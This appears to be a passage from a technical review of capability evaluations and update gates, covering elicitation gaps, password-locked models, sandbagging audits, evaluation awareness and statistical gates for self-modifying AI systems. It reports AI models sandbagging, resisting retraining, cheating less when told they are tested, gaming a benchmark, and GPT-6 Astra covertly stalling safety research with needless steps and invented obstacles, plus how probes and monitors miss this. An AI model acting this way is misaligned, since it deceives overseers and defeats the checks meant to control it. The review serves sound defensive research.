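The strongest models gained little, probably because they already solved most of the benchmark's tasks. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, also gained little, because it made poor use of the help. On SkillsBench, it loaded a written skill in only 25% of its runs, and when it did, it followed the instructions 14% of the time. Opus 4.6 loaded a skill in 96% of its runs and followed the instructions in 76% of those. The pattern is less regular on the other benchmarks. On SkillsBench, Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 15.1 points, and Qwen3-235B gained only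 1.1.

If a small, freely available model can write useful harness improvements, a developer deciding on an update can't control who makes them. An update that only taught a weak model to follow long instructions could also greatly increase how much the model gains from existing harnesses. So an evaluator who measured the elicitation gap on the old version can't simply add the same number of points to the new version's score.

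### Testing elicitation on models with hidden abilities

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability the evaluators have missed. Researchers therefore use model organisms, in this case models trained to hide a known ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model's score with the password measures its true ability. The same researchers or others then try to recover as much of that score as they can without the password.

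Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a weaker model left a large part of the ability hidden, however many the researchers used. This is a concern for very strong models, because people may be unable to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

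Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a good answer, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming and error-finding, but did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. In that case the locked model almost never produced a correct solution, so the training had almost nothing to strengthen.

The Elicitation Game, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, it used models trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts their internal activations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, prompting recovered the hidden ability even from these models, and combining several techniques helped further. On programming tasks, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models, and only further training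 worked. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, was ineffective. So even if prompting is enough on a multiple-choice test, it may not be enough for longer work such as writing an exploit.

Both studies may make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be good at the task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals of their own.

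### Abilities that fine-tuning reveals or teaches

A model that fails a test before fine-tuning and passes afterwards may have had the ability all along or may have learned it from the examples. Donoway and colleagues point out that the two cases can look identical before fine-tuning. The type of training doesn't show which one occurred either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

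The experiments on description length showed that the amount of training needed is a better clue to whether a model already had a skill. If three worked examples raise a model's score on a network intrusion test from 5% to 60%, the model almost certainly had the skill already. An older model known to lack the skill is a useful control. If it improves just as much from the same examples, the examples probably taught the skill.

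When deciding whether to allow an update, how much the fine-tuning costs matters more than whether it reveals a skill the model already had or teaches a new one. If criminals could obtain the weights and fine-tune the model to perform a dangerous task for $500, the model is dangerous either way. The distinction matters for finding out what the update changed, and a relearning test on the models from before and after the update can help show this.

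### How unequal elicitation distorts a comparison

A measured score $s$ is the true ability $c$ minus the elicitation gap $g$, so the measured difference between two versions is

$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} = (c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}) - (g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the old version could solve 60% of a set of tasks at its best and the new one 70%. After months of work on prompts, the old version scores 57%. The new one scores 52% in its first week of testing, so the update looks like a loss of 5 points when it is really a gain of 10. If the evaluators had built a new harness for the new version, scored it at 67%, and reused an earlier score of 45% for the old version, the update would look like a gain of 22 points.

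Testing two models under the same conditions can still underestimate one more than the other. METR's early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in one of its two harnesses and GPT-5 in the other, so using either harness for both would favour one model. A shared cap on tokens tends to hide more of the newer model's ability, because newer models make better use of a large number of tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend in hacking was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

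The elicitation gap also changes after the test. A model that passed in March has the same weights in September, but by then users may have better harnesses and cheaper tokens. The harness search described earlier raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on IT tasks from 26% to 70% without any training. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that far more people can make such improvements than can afford to train a leading model, and suggested that safeguards should start below the level known to be dangerous. A safety margin therefore has to cover the elicitation gap, among other things.

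### A protocol for comparing versions

Evaluators should test the old and new versions in the same set-up, with the same number of tokens and attempts and the same staff time, and then test each version in the best set-up they can find for it. The first comparison helps show what the update changed. The decision about a danger threshold should rest on the new version's best result. AISI's protocol adds a pilot study, shared records of failed methods, and a strict separation between the tasks used to improve prompts and those used for scoring. It also relates the effort to the attacker's skill and computing budget, which differ between a criminal group and a lone amateur.

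The result should be a curve of score against effort. McFadyen and colleagues measure whether the curve has flattened by comparing the score $y$ at the largest budget $B$ with the score at half of it:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

If a model solves 40% of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. If that trend continued, the model would solve 53% with 500 million tokens, so a limit of 50% would offer little protection against a well-funded attacker. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as weak growth, which is a demanding standard for a small test. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, so at a slope of 1 point, doubling the budget would add only about one success among the 355 runs. At $10 a run, measuring the whole curve would cost about $3,550 per version,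 which is cheap enough to repeat.

Developers should repeat the test whenever a clearly better harness or fine-tuning method appears, or when a large drop in prices makes bigger budgets affordable. The retest should include versions already in use, because they may have crossed the threshold since they passed. If a model behind a company's own interface fails the retest, the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. A company can't recall published weights, so before publishing them it should test with fine-tuning and with a much larger budget than attackers are likely to have today.

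## Checking whether the model is underperforming on purpose

Most elicitation methods assume the model is trying to do well. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of its ability is sandbagging, and extra tokens or a better harness may not raise its score.

### How sandbagging would affect a gate

A safety gate is meant to detect a rise in dangerous ability, which a model could hide by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Suppose a developer halts any update if the upper bound on the new model's success rate in a simulated attack is above 20%. The model could succeed 40% of the time but deliberately succeeds only 10% of the time. After 100 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 15%, and after 1,000 it is below 12%. The model passes both times, and the longer test makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

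A wider safety margin may not help if the model is sandbagging. An ordinary elicitation gap depends on the evaluators' prompts and tools, not on where they set the limit. But a sandbagging model that guessed the limit could underperform by as much as it needed to stay under it.

Van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging for tests of AI in 2024. They showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). The models were instructed to do this, so the experiments did not show that they would choose to sandbag.

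A low score can have causes other than deliberate underperformance by the model. Refusals are usually easy to spot, and evaluators can reduce them by testing a version with less safety training. A model that gives up early may only need a harness that tells it to continue. A developer who wants a low score can test carelessly or train the model to fail, which is a reason to bring in outside testers. Training can also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that shallow unlearning may suppress a model's knowledge without removing it, and that training a model not to refuse may make it underperform without openly refusing.

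OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a definition that covers most of these cases. It includes any tendency to perform significantly differently in tests than under real conditions, whatever the motive. This definition suits a decision about whether to allow an update, because a hidden ability is dangerous whether or not the model meant to hide it. The motive still matters when choosing a remedy, since a model with a reason to hide an ability may also resist attempts to bring it out.

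*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models with a method that psychologists use on people suspected of faking symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about one in 7,000, so someone who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models mostly favoured one position in the list of answers instead of avoiding the right answer, so the test did not detect them. The test could also miss a model that underperforms to pass a gate, because the model only needs to score below the gate's limit, not below chance.

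### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes the most thorough attempt so far to catch sandbagging models. Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic formed two teams of three or four people, plus a referee. The red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three were harmless decoys, some with odd habits. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which of five tests: reasoning, programming, hacking exercises, expert science questions and tic-tac-toe.

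A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its trigger than without. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model, and present understandable evidence for each accusation. They could compare the five models with a small model they knew to be honest, but not with one another. They had 160 hours of work in the first phase and 80 in the second, and could train the models only in the second.

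| Model | What it really did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Their percentages probably overstate their confidence, because the rules rewarded firm answers, but they also ranked the models in the wrong order. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, they had identified one of two sandbaggers and accused no harmless model.

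The researchers tried ten methods: three black-box, four white-box and three based on further training. They tried the three methods marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Family | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and wrongly accused harmless models |
| Black box | Prompts meant to raise the score | Helped some harmless models more than Cedar |
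| Black box | Having the model write the user's part | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than harmless models |
| White box | Probes for deception | Pointed clearly to Cedar, failed on Oak and gave false alarms |
| White box | Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as the deception probes |
| White box | Adding noise to the weights* | Scores rose slightly more where models were sandbagging, but not reliably |
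| White box | Looking for suspicious features* | Found some, but perhaps not enough to avoid false alarms |
| Training | One correct example from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers |
| Training | An example from a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training | Training the model not to refuse | Raised no scores |

The black-box methods failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's real mistakes. A transcript can reveal a clumsy pretence, but if the model pretends well, the transcript may contain nothing that distinguishes pretence from lack of skill.

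Probes did better, giving Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and the scores were higher without its trigger than with it. But the blue team could not be sure what the probes had learned to detect, and the habits of some decoys also set the probes off. The team therefore gave little weight to the probe results, even though they were its best clue.

Probes had looked stronger in an earlier AISI experiment reported by Bloom and Cooney. Researchers told a model to do badly on hacking exercises. A second model that read the transcripts ranked a sandbagged run as more likely to be sandbagged than an honest one 74% of the time, while probes did so 97% to 99% of the time. The experiment had only 17 sandbagged transcripts, and sandbagging on instruction may be easier to detect than sandbagging learned in training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head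 functional networks* (2026) reviews later work and reports that probe performance varies between models and generalises poorly across kinds of deception.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew on a single correct solution written by a stronger Claude model. Cedar's scores rose so much across several tests that the team changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time to do the same for hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that training Oak on one example raised its hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

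Scores also rose on some tests where models were not underperforming on purpose. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small model known to be honest gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. The size of a gain also did not show how much a model had been hiding, since Oak's trigger raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

These false alarms matter much less for a gate than they did in the game, because an evaluator can use the higher score to measure capability without working out whether the model was sandbagging. If an honest model gains 10 points from one example, its first score understated what a user with the same example could get from it. Removing sandbagging may therefore be easier than detecting it, and the researchers recommend that developers train models on each test before scoring them. Detection is still worth pursuing because, as AISI's *Auditing games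 for sandbagging detection* points out, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too.

Training a model on an example from one test didn't always raise its score on another. One science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but examples from the reasoning and programming tests had no effect on Oak's. So an evaluator can't train a model on harmless tasks and assume that this will also reveal its dangerous abilities. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write a perfect example, and outside testers often can't train the model at all. Training on another model's solutions may also disrupt a reasoning model's thinking.

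The game may have made sandbagging harder to detect than it would be in practice in some ways, and easier in others. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, note that a real sandbagger would probably have to work out when and how to underperform, and might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it. The red team's models had the habit built in. But a model with goals of its own might also adapt to the auditors' methods. Taylor and Bloom also concede that a password-locked model is structurally no different from an honest model that does better with a certain prompt, so the auditors may have failed partly because there was little difference to find. Both games together involved only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate.

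### Whether a model could resist the training

Both sandbagging models revealed their hidden ability after training on one example, but neither had an incentive to conceal it. A model with such an incentive might perform well whenever it detected that it was in training, then underperform again afterwards. Nobody has yet shown to what extent a capable model could sustain this.

Reinforcement learning has a more specific weakness, because it can only strengthen good answers that the model produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid producing good answers on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to restore the ability with reinforcement learning. The models resisted the retraining and still did well on related tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly succeeded in restoring performance with reinforcement learning in 2024, but their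 models imitated a weaker model, whereas the *Exploration Hacking* models followed a deliberate strategy.

Monitors could detect that the models were underperforming on purpose, and fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored the ability. So a score that stays flat under reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and evaluators should also try fine-tuning on worked examples wherever they can get good ones.

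Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings than when the researchers gave it to them directly. The models lacked the tendency to act on a plan to resist more than the ability to make one.

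### Searching the records of real models

The evidence from ordinary test runs is mostly reassuring, though weak. AISI had Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 records of AI agents at work in its tests from January to March 2025. Sonnet 4 flagged 12 for possible sandbagging, and the researchers who checked them judged all 12 false alarms. On about 100 artificial records, Sonnet 4 had caught 84% of the sandbagging. If real cases were as easy to spot, finding none in 2,700 would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.13% of runs. But the researchers had told the models in the artificial cases to leave notes about their strategy, and a model that was really sandbagging might not write any.

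METR went further in its tests of GPT-5 the same year by asking OpenAI about the model's training. A monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that these failures reflected real limits. It then asked OpenAI to confirm the assumptions behind this conclusion. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that the results fitted the trend in effective training compute and that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve them.

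METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this assurance checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist usefully complements reading transcripts, because a developer knows things about a model's training that no outside test can reveal, but it relies on the developer's word. When METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, it noted that it had not verified the answers. It also searched 81 transcripts, and all seven that its monitor flagged for sandbagging were false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier tests. METR concluded that sandbagging was unlikely but called its evidence weak.

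METR considered the GPT-5 result safe mainly because faking it without detection would have required a much more capable model. That reason gets weaker with every generation, and METR expected to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning, as models approached dangerous levels of capability. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in scenarios designed to bring out deception, GPT-5 already sometimes deliberately underperformed to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

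### GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed in the company's daily work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model added unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one project that was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

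OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Most of Astra's gap remained after OpenAI removed open refusals and every run in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to hold back. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI also removed runs in which Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt.

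OpenAI has no evidence that Astra was following a strategy. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

The finding matters for capability tests even if the behaviour has an innocent explanation. Hacking and biology tests may seem at least as dubious as safety research, so a model could quietly underperform on them for the same reason. In most of the original cases, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers noticed it because the model's work was worse than they expected, then confirmed it by comparing the model with another one and by framing the task differently. Evaluators could similarly present the same hacking task once as a security test and once as routine maintenance,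 and compare the results.

Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra on what would happen if the model tried to sandbag covertly: "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

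### Models that recognise tests

A model that underperformed all the time would be useless to its users, so a model hiding an ability would need to detect when it was being tested. Models are getting better at this. GPT-5 once named the exact METR task it was working on, though in other runs it guessed wrong.

To measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an audit of the model's conduct. A judge then scores, out of 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this recognition influenced a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives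 little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement had little effect on the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one artificial task.

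Both findings are about how models behaved, and neither shows that a model scored lower on a test of ability. Recognising a test doesn't imply failing it on purpose. GPT-5 sometimes knew that METR was testing it, yet its time horizon was on trend. But a pass is informative only if a model with the ability would have been more likely to exceed the limit. In the earlier example of a gate that catches 80% of crossings, a pass lowered the chance that an update had crossed the threshold from 5% to about 1.2%. If half of the models that crossed the threshold recognised the test and stayed below the limit, a pass would lower the chance only to 3.4%. If all of them did, a pass would raise it to 5.5%, because the gate would stop only harmless updates.

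### Comparing test scores with pretraining loss

Evaluators can also compare a model's score with the score they would expect from its pretraining loss. A model that predicts text better than its predecessors usually does better on tasks too, so one that doesn't is worth investigating. The loss is measured on the base model, which has had no reinforcement learning and has probably had little chance to develop a reason to hide its abilities.

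Suppose a developer's last four models had losses of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 and solved 20%, 27%, 33% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Extending that trend to a new model with a loss of 0.70 predicts a score of about 53%. If the limit is 50% and the model scores 41%, it passes, even though its predicted score was above the limit. The best forecasting method in the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues was typically off by about 8 points on benchmark scores, so a shortfall of 12 points is a reason to investigate but not enough to conclude that the model underperformed on purpose.

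METR used a looser version of this check for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave more weight to the result matching OpenAI's expectations from scaling laws than to its own search of the transcripts. The advantage is that the new model can't influence expectations formed from earlier models. No published study seems to have tested how often such a comparison would detect sandbagging.

Many innocent causes could produce the same shortfall. The new model may have had less reinforcement learning than its predecessors, as GPT-4.5 had less than o3. Its loss may have fallen because it predicts poetry or legal documents better, which doesn't improve hacking. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, or changed how the model splits text into tokens without adjusting the loss for the change. The harness may suit the older models better, or the tasks may require many steps, so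 that the score stays flat while the accuracy of each step improves. Loss also predicts scores on many tests poorly, as Lourie and colleagues found.

The auditing game included an example of how expectations can mislead. The red team made Yew by copying the small honest model and padding the copy to look larger without making it more capable. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, became suspicious when it behaved like a small one, and ended up 95% sure that it was sandbagging.

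A score that matches the forecast is only weak evidence against sandbagging, because forecasts are too rough to reveal a small amount of it. The comparison also doesn't work for updates made after pretraining, because they leave the base model's loss unchanged. For those updates, evaluators can compare related abilities instead. If an update makes a model much better at finding ordinary software bugs but no better at finding ones an attacker could exploit, evaluators need to explain why the second ability didn't improve.

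When a score falls short of the forecast, the developer can fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and test it again. If the score rises to the forecast, the gate should use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. If it doesn't, an innocent cause becomes more likely, and the developer can check the training data and the test harness. Until those checks are finished, the cautious choice is to assume the model is as capable as its loss predicts.

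## Gates inside systems that modify themselves

Some experimental AI systems propose their own updates, often dozens in a row, and a program decides which ones to keep. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into four stages: the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes an edit to itself, evaluates the edit, and adopts it if it passes.

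A coding agent may notice that its programs often crash. It adds a line to its own instructions to run every program before submitting it, then attempts 40 test problems with and without the new line. If it solves more problems with the line, the system keeps the line and repeats the process with the new instructions. Prompts are the easiest to edit, but a system can also edit its stored notes, its program code, the rest of its harness or, by training on its own output, its weights. Some systems can also edit the procedure that proposes and tests later edits.

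### From proofs to tests

The strictest gate for such a loop is in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. Before making a rewrite, the program must prove mathematically that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the program won't take a small gain now if waiting is worth more. The program searches for this proof using axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and utility function, which puts a value on future rewards.

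If the axioms are true, this gate never accepts a rewrite that lowers expected utility. However, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. It also has to ignore helpful rewrites whose proofs would take more time or memory than it has.

Nobody can even write down axioms that would prove that adding a line to the prompt helps a language model with billions of weights, but we can test the line on 200 tasks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement on a stated test. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, but if the tests are valid, it keeps the chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help below a level the user chooses.

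### Keeping every edit that raises the score

Most self-modifying systems use a much looser rule, the greedy gate, which keeps any edit that scores higher than the current version on a small test set. Suppose a worthless edit changes the result on 8 of 40 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The edited version will score higher about 36% of the time, so a loop that tried 50 such edits would keep about 18 of them.

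*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often a greedy gate accepts useless edits when small open models edit their own prompts. The loop tested each edit on the same 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 showed whether the edit had helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. The greedy gate accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate questions. In another experiment, no large improvement was available. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them brought no gain, and one model ended up 4.9 points worse.

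ZayxShawn's alternative treats each test as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of $E = 1$ and looks only at questions on which the two versions' results differ. After each of these, the stake changes to

$$E \leftarrow E\,\big(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\big)$$

where $w$ is 1 if the new version was right and 0 if the old one was. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20. For a worthless edit the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluator looks at the result. Eight wins in a row are enough, and each loss takes nearly two further wins to make up.

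In the first experiment, this gate accepted only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer test questions than the greedy gate. In the second experiment, it accepted almost nothing. It is somewhat less sensitive to small gains. When ZayxShawn planted a milder flaw whose removal was worth about 18 points, the gate gained 14 of those points on average.

A model that invents its own tests can do even worse. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and choose what to test and when to stop. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions. For a sample of the edits, each model then answered one of its own test questions under both the old and the new prompt. A judge picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same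 when the order of the answers was swapped.

The judge could not tell GPT-4o's new version from the old one at any of 20 sampled steps. For GPT-5.1, it preferred the old version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of its drafts and always stopped early. Its new versions won 7 of 10 comparisons. None of the models' 631 notes explaining their decisions mentioned that a difference between two answers might be due to chance.

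However, the judge was GPT-4o, the same model that had made the edits, and it compared one pair of answers per question. It detected no difference, but there may have been one. This test would almost certainly have missed a rare new skill, so a system's own finding that an edit changed nothing is poor evidence for a safety gate to rely on.

### A margin and a limit on flexibility

Some edits make a system more flexible, for example by adding memory, tools or layers. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) determined when added flexibility removes the guarantee that good results on known examples will carry over to new ones. They measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way.

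Suppose a system sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 3, it can match any labelling of four points, even a random one, so its VC dimension is 4. Getting those four points right is therefore no evidence that it will get a fifth right. If each edit raises the degree by one, the fit to the known examples never gets worse, so a gate that checks only the fit will pass every edit, and the system will eventually be able to memorize any set of examples.

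Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all predictors that the system could reach through the edits its policy allows. The theorem is

$$\text{learning is guaranteed} \iff \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K \text{ for some finite } K$$

"Guaranteed" means that, for any margin above zero, some finite number of examples is enough to get within that margin of the best predictor in $\mathcal{G}$, whatever the source of the data. With $m$ examples, the gap between measured and true error is, up to a constant factor, at most $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/m}$ with probability $1-\delta$. For $K = 100$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 10 percentage points, ignoring the constant factor. If $K$ can grow without limit, no number of examples is enough for the guarantee. The limit on $K$ has to cover all the reachable predictors together, because choosing among many versions can also fit noise.

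The Two-Gate rule follows from this theorem. It accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside a family with a fixed VC limit $K$ and its measured error $\hat{R}$ on a separate test set is low enough:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Each of the two measurements can be off by $\varepsilon$, so the margin includes it twice, and $\tau$ is the smallest true gain worth having. If the old error is 30%, $\varepsilon$ is 2 points and $\tau$ is 1 point, the new version's measured error must be 25% or lower. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least 1 point. If the best reachable error is 10%, the system can make at most 20 such edits. The loop can reuse the same test set as long as its designers fix the family and the margins before seeing any results.

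The required test sets are far too large for language models. A prompt of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{1000}$ forms. A standard bound requires about 460,000 questions to guarantee that the measured error is within 5 percentage points of the truth for every possible prompt, and edits to the weights would require far more. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case bounds suggest, but they argue that a system free to enlarge itself repeatedly can't rely on this.

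The guarantee also depends on what they call gate integrity. A system that can edit the gate may benefit from loosening it, and a second gate to protect the first could need protection too. They don't claim to solve this regress. The available remedies are to make the gate unchangeable, have someone outside the system enforce it, or require every edit of the gate to preserve the same limit.

### Deciding when a loop should end

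A loop can also run for too long. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, leave the greedy gate in place and add an alarm that ends the run once further edits are no longer worthwhile. For each question, they set $X$ to 1 if the proposed version is right where the current one was wrong, to −1 in the opposite case, and to 0 if the results agree. They then bet that the average gain has fallen below a minimum $\varepsilon$, here one percentage point:

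$$W \leftarrow W\,\big(1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)\big)$$

The stake $W$ shrinks when edits help and grows when they don't. At the largest bet allowed, $\lambda = 0.5$, a round of 200 questions with no changes multiplies it by 2.7, so four such rounds would reach the alarm level of 20. Losses from the useful early rounds could delay the alarm, so the procedure starts a fresh stake in every round and follows the largest. It estimates that improvement ended in the round where the largest stake began, and returns the version from just before that round.

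The main experiments used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which improved a written guide to its own tasks.

| Test | Stopped at round | Computation saved (tokens) | Accuracy of returned version | Accuracy after the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

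None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, although the 95% interval for OfficeQA runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4. On LiveMath, a set of mathematics questions, the full run eventually accepted a guide telling the model to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was so often the right answer in the test. The alarm had gone off eight rounds earlier, but it detected only that real gains had stopped, not the cheating.

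The method formally guarantees only that, if worthwhile improvement continued, the average time to a false alarm would be at least 20 rounds, or half of a 40-round run. Like the rule based on learnable information gain, it can save computation and avoid late damage.

### Gains on failed tasks and losses on solved ones

An edit that fixes one failure can break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the gains are certain to outweigh the losses when the model stays fixed and only its harness changes:

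$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \ge L - (1 - Z)\,d$$

$J$ is the average success rate, and $Z$ is the share of tasks the old version fails. $L$ is how much the edit raises the average by solving some of those failed tasks, and $d$ is the average change, up or down, on the tasks the old version solved. If the old version fails 20% of tasks and the edit solves two fifths of them, $L$ is 8 points. An average change of 5 points on the other 80% could lower the overall average by at most 4 points, so the true gain is at least 4 points.

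Their gate, a different rule also called Two-Gate, accepts an edit only if this lower bound stays above zero after allowing for measurement error. The rule limits how far the agent can improve. When the agent fails only 5% of tasks, a perfect fix adds 5 points, but a rule that allows for changes of 5 points elsewhere has to subtract 4.75 of them, leaving 0.25. Measuring each edit's actual losses raises this limit, but confirming an improvement still takes more test runs as the remaining gains shrink.

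A gate that requires this much evidence rejects most good edits when the test set is small. Cai and colleagues had an agent write 288 harness edits for programming problems. The original gate, which used 48 tasks, passed only 2 of them. In later, repeated tests, between 26% and 39% of the edits appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them.

### How errors add up over many tests

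Suppose a safety gate has a 5% chance of passing an update that it should halt, and a system submits 50 such updates for independent tests. The chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

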